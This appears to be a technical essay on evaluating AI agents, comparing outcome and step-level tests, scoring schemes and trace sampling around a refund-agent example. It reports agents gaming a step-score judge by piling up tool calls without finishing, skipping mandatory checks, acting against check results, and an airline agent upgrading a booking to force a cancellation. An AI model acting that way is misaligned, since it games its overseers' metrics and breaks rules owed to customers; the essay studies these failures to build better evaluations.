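Anthropic advises against the common habit of checking that an agent made specific tool calls in a set order. It has found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It concludes that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the steps it took.

If the shop added a field to its order records showing whether each item still qualifies for a refund, a good agent would read the field and stop calling the separate eligibility tool. The agent would be faster and no less careful, and the outcome tests would still pass, but every path test that requires the call would fail. The team would then have to rewrite those tests or train the agent to make a call it no longer needs.

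Outcome tests can be brittle too. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. One reason was that a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Anthropic reports a score of 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness. Requiring more precision than the task needs makes a test brittle, whether it checks a number or the order of tool calls.

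Google's advice depends on the task. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend strictly checking for a specific action when a simple task has one best solution. In their example, an agent must report the current weather in Mountain View, California, and fails if it doesn't search the web. An outcome check would be weaker, because a guess of "sunny" would often be right. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. They suggest checks such as an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. A judge can't assess safety from the final database alone, so even this outcome-based check covers some of the agent's steps.

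Mullen and Gunderman treat the two kinds of test as complementary. A benchmark score can move by a few percentage points without the team knowing why, whereas a test of one behaviour shows what changed.

### When an agent learns the metric

A step score becomes less trustworthy once someone optimises for it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, demonstrated this by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to edit film trailers. Their training method rewards attempts that do better than other attempts at the same task. In some versions, an LLM judge also scored every turn:

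```
signal for a turn = outcome term + λ × step term
```

The weight λ sets how much the step scores count. With λ fixed at 0.5, the judge's scores continued to rise late in training while the outcome scores fell. The agent had learned to gather evidence without finishing:

| Training signal | Overall outcome score | Tool calls per run | Runs that exhausted their budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
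| Outcome and steps, λ fixed | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and steps, λ reduced to zero partway | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Step scores were still useful early in training, since the version that phased them out did best overall. Most of its advantage came from the longest task, which was adding sound and transitions to a rough cut. On that task, even training with a fixed weight on step scores beat outcome-only training (0.239 against 0.201).

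Training on outcomes alone can fail in the opposite way. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on simulated customer service and system administration. Agents rewarded only for outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run, for instance by acting before checking a precondition. When code also penalised each forbidden action, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. The complete method also rewarded compliant actions and began with a few demonstrations of correct behaviour.

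The penalty didn't work without an outcome reward. In a theorem-proving experiment, agents trained only to avoid errors stopped making serious attempts, and their success rate fell to about zero in every repetition. A refund agent trained only to avoid unauthorised payments could likewise learn to refuse every customer.

Li and Shi also replaced the code with a judge that used the same small model as the agent. The judge detected every violation the code did, but about 6% of its flags were false, and agents trained on its scores completed no tasks. Agents trained with the code succeeded a third of the time on average, though results varied greatly between the three repetitions. A judge accurate enough to find faults in a log may therefore still be unsuitable as a training signal.

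Code checks have limits as well. On airline tasks from τ-bench, none of the rule sets that Li and Shi tried beat outcome-only training on average. The rules could exclude forbidden changes to a booking but couldn't identify which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

Other training methods limit what an agent can gain from its step scores. *OpenReward* (2025) rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. Its model searched too much without this condition and too little with outcome rewards alone. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses the risk that an agent could satisfy a rule about fixing and retrying by running the same test command several times. It scores each tool call −1 or 0, so the agent can lose points for empty repetition but can't gain any by adding calls.

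The problem can also arise without training. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a language model rewrite an agent's instructions until a failing behavioural test passes, while the other tests guard against side effects. If the test only requires a call to the eligibility tool, an instruction to call the tool would satisfy it, even if the agent then ignored the answer. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for following long sets of workplace rules, found that agents frequently ran a required check and then acted against its result. A better test would require the eligibility tool to have approved a refund for the same order, and for at least the same amount, before the agent made the payment.

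Balanced test sets also help. Anthropic warns that testing only whether an agent searches when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. So the refund agent's tests should include customers who need no eligibility check, such as someone asking when a parcel will arrive.

### Rules that are part of the task

The outcome-first argument assumes that different paths to the same result are equally good, but some paths break rules that apply regardless of the result. Li and Shi give the example of an agent that settles a billing dispute by phoning someone who has refused contact, or by bypassing a bank's identity check. Both are unacceptable even if the settlement is good.

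A simple test for such a rule is whether the shop would still object after learning that the refund was correct. It probably wouldn't object to an extra order lookup, but it probably would object to a skipped identity check, because it owes that check to every customer whose account someone might try to misuse.

The run alone doesn't always show whether a step is acceptable. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents, gives the example of an agent that should fetch a product description directly but searches the catalogue first. The description is correct, but the workflow's owner has to decide whether the extra search is acceptable and write that decision into the test. Sharma and colleagues point out that system prompts usually don't separate mandatory rules from advice, and suggest structured policies that do.

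People who write tests and checkers may read the same policy differently. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations, after upgrading one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. It never checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database matched the expected one. *Soteria* calls the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But since the databases matched, the expected one almost certainly included the upgrade too, so the benchmark's author seems to have considered it legitimate. The missing flight check is stronger evidence that the agent broke a rule.

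A route that breaks a mandatory rule isn't one of the valid alternatives that Anthropic wants to protect. But a mandatory rule can still let the agent choose its tools. Under the rule "No refund until the agent has confirmed the delivery date and the return limit", the agent could use either the eligibility tool or the new field in the order record, while "Always call the eligibility tool" would prevent it from relying on the order record alone.

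### Three ways to combine the scores

Developers often want one number per run. Anthropic lists three options: a weighted score with a threshold, a binary score that requires every grader to pass, and a hybrid. These options give very different results for the refund run, which had a perfect outcome but skipped the eligibility check.

The run has seven scores, one for the outcome and one for each of the six steps. The eligibility check scored 0 and the rest scored 1, so the equal-weight average is 6/7, or 86%. A run would also average 86% if the agent did everything correctly but the payment service lost the refund after accepting it. Giving the outcome half the total weight separates the two runs, with 92% for the first and 50% for the second, but a skipped eligibility check still counts the same as a skipped reply. Extra successful steps also dilute the failure, so 14 more successful lookups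 would raise the first run's equal-weight average to 95%.

A gate prevents good marks from making up for a serious failure. Cao and colleagues, who found violations in more than a quarter of each model's successes, multiply the outcome by their six conditions:

```
gated score = outcome × condition 1 × condition 2 × ... × condition 6
```

Every term is 0 or 1, so the skipped check makes the whole score 0. The gate treats every violation as equally serious, and its score doesn't reflect partial improvement. An agent that used to break four conditions per run and now breaks one still scores 0.

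Gates also accumulate the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of sound runs on each of six conditions, and the errors are independent, the gate rejects 17% of sound successes (1 − 0.97⁶). Restricting the gate to the few mandatory rules, and checking those with code where possible, reduces both problems.

AgentPex uses a compromise. Sharma and colleagues give each evaluator a score from 0 to 100 and a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (important) or 1 (low priority). The total is the weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest critical score:

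```
total = min( lowest critical score,  Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight) )
```

The evaluators for output rules and for the predicted plan are always critical. The one for the final state has low priority unless the outcome is wrong, in which case it becomes critical. The table applies the formula to the refund run with five of the seven evaluators and invented scores. The result depends on whether the plan that AgentPex predicted for the task happened to include the eligibility check:

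| Evaluator | Weight | Score if the plan includes the check | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rules | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted plan | 3 | 60 | 100 |
| Order of steps | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Arguments | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Final state | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 78 | 89 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **89** |

The agent did the same thing in both columns. The 29-point difference comes from the predicted plan, because the step-order evaluator isn't critical and can't cap the total. In the airline run with duplicate bookings, the total of 85 likewise came from four stylistic lapses, because AgentPex treats all output rules as critical.

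The left-hand column also counts one mistake twice. The skipped check lowers the scores for both the plan and the order of steps, which takes 22 points off the average, 11 for each. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a worse case, in which one invented argument fails the checks on the argument, then the plan, then the final state. They propose grouping related violations under their root cause and merging overlapping rules before scoring.

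Once the cap applies, it can hide further failures. If malformed calls that the agent later repaired had reduced the argument score in the left-hand column from 100 to 0, the weighted average would have fallen to exactly 60, but the total wouldn't have changed.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, keep the measurements separate from the decision. Their framework records a list of measurements for each run, then applies a success rule that the team has chosen in advance. The rule can require both a correct outcome and compliance with selected procedures. For the refund run, the record might be:

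```
outcome correct           yes
mandatory rules broken    1 (refund without eligibility check)
repeated calls            0
success                   no
```

The decision is as strict as a gate, but the record shows why the run failed and lets the team track repeated calls without failing runs for them. If the shop later makes the eligibility check optional for small refunds, it can apply the new rule to the old measurements without rerunning the judges.

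A single success rate can also leave out how much human help an agent needs. Chatrath and colleagues tested agents that audit medical records and pass uncertain cases to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For both agents to reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

### Using the three levels together

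Evaluation at all three levels is practical if each method runs only where it is needed. Code checks use very few resources, so they can run on every span. For the refund agent, they would look for malformed arguments, tool errors, repeated calls, and refunds without an earlier approval for the same order. The last check needs the whole trace, not just the payment span.

A code check can fail without anyone noticing. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that passed on the basis of checks it had never run. Comparing the number of items evaluated with the number expected would have caught the error. If the shop issued 400 refunds yesterday and the eligibility rule evaluated none of them, its report of zero violations doesn't show whether the refunds were eligible.

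LLM judges are better suited to a sample of traces. AgentPex uses about nine model calls and costs $0.019 per trace, so a team with 100,000 traces a day would pay $1,900 a day to judge them all or $190 to judge a tenth. AWS lets developers evaluate a fixed percentage of live sessions, such as 10%, or select sessions with filters. Filtering for large refunds or repeated errors will find more faults per dollar, but the team also needs a random sample because the filtered sessions would overstate how often faults occur.

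A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If one trace in 1,000 has a particular fault, a random sample of 1,000 traces has a 63% chance of including at least one example, and the judge might still miss it. If code can check for the fault, running that check on all 100,000 traces would find about 100 examples.

Goal checks should run on finished threads, since a customer may correct or extend her request at any point. AWS offers evaluators for sessions, traces and tool calls, which roughly match the division between thread-level and step-level evaluation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), developers can also supply statements of what a session should achieve, reference answers and expected tool sequences. These are mainly useful in tests, since live conversations have no predefined correct answers.

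When a thread fails its goal check, the lower levels help explain why. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, part of a collection of answers about LLM evaluation, recommends measuring end-to-end success first and then diagnosing steps in the workflows that fail most often. For one failed refund thread, the procedure would be:

1. Find the trace in which the conversation went wrong. AWS's dashboard, for example, lets a developer select a session and see the results for its traces.
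2. Read the trace from the start and mark the first failed span that the agent didn't repair. If the failure is a missing step, mark the place where the step should have been.
3. Record the last step that succeeded before it.
4. Reproduce the failure with the simplest test that still fails, and use several turns only if the failure depends on the conversation.

The first unrepaired failure isn't always the cause, so it helps to correct the suspected step and rerun the rest. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) found that rerunning workflows from the suspected steps gave more accurate diagnoses than reading the logs alone, though rerunning still identified the right cause only 65.8% of the time.

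After 50 failed threads, the shop might have this table:

| Last step that succeeded | First step that failed | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| None | Verify the customer | 3 |
| Verify the customer | Look up the order | 6 |
| Look up the order | Read the policy | 21 |
| Read the policy | Check eligibility | 12 |
| Check eligibility | Issue the refund | 5 |
| Issue the refund | Reply | 3 |

The table gives failure counts, not failure rates, so the step with the most failures may not be the one that fails most often. If 2,000 threads reached the policy search and only 100 reached the refund, the search failed about 1% of the time and the refund 5%. The search's higher count is still a reason to start there. It also comes early in the run, and hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025) argues that early fixes have more effect because errors cascade.

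This table includes only failed threads, so it omits masked failures. The run that paid $60 without an eligibility check passed its goal check, so the shop needs a separate list for passing threads that broke a mandatory rule. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will start to ignore alerts if minor style lapses appear beside security problems. An unverified refund should therefore trigger an alert immediately, while repeated lookups can go into a weekly count.
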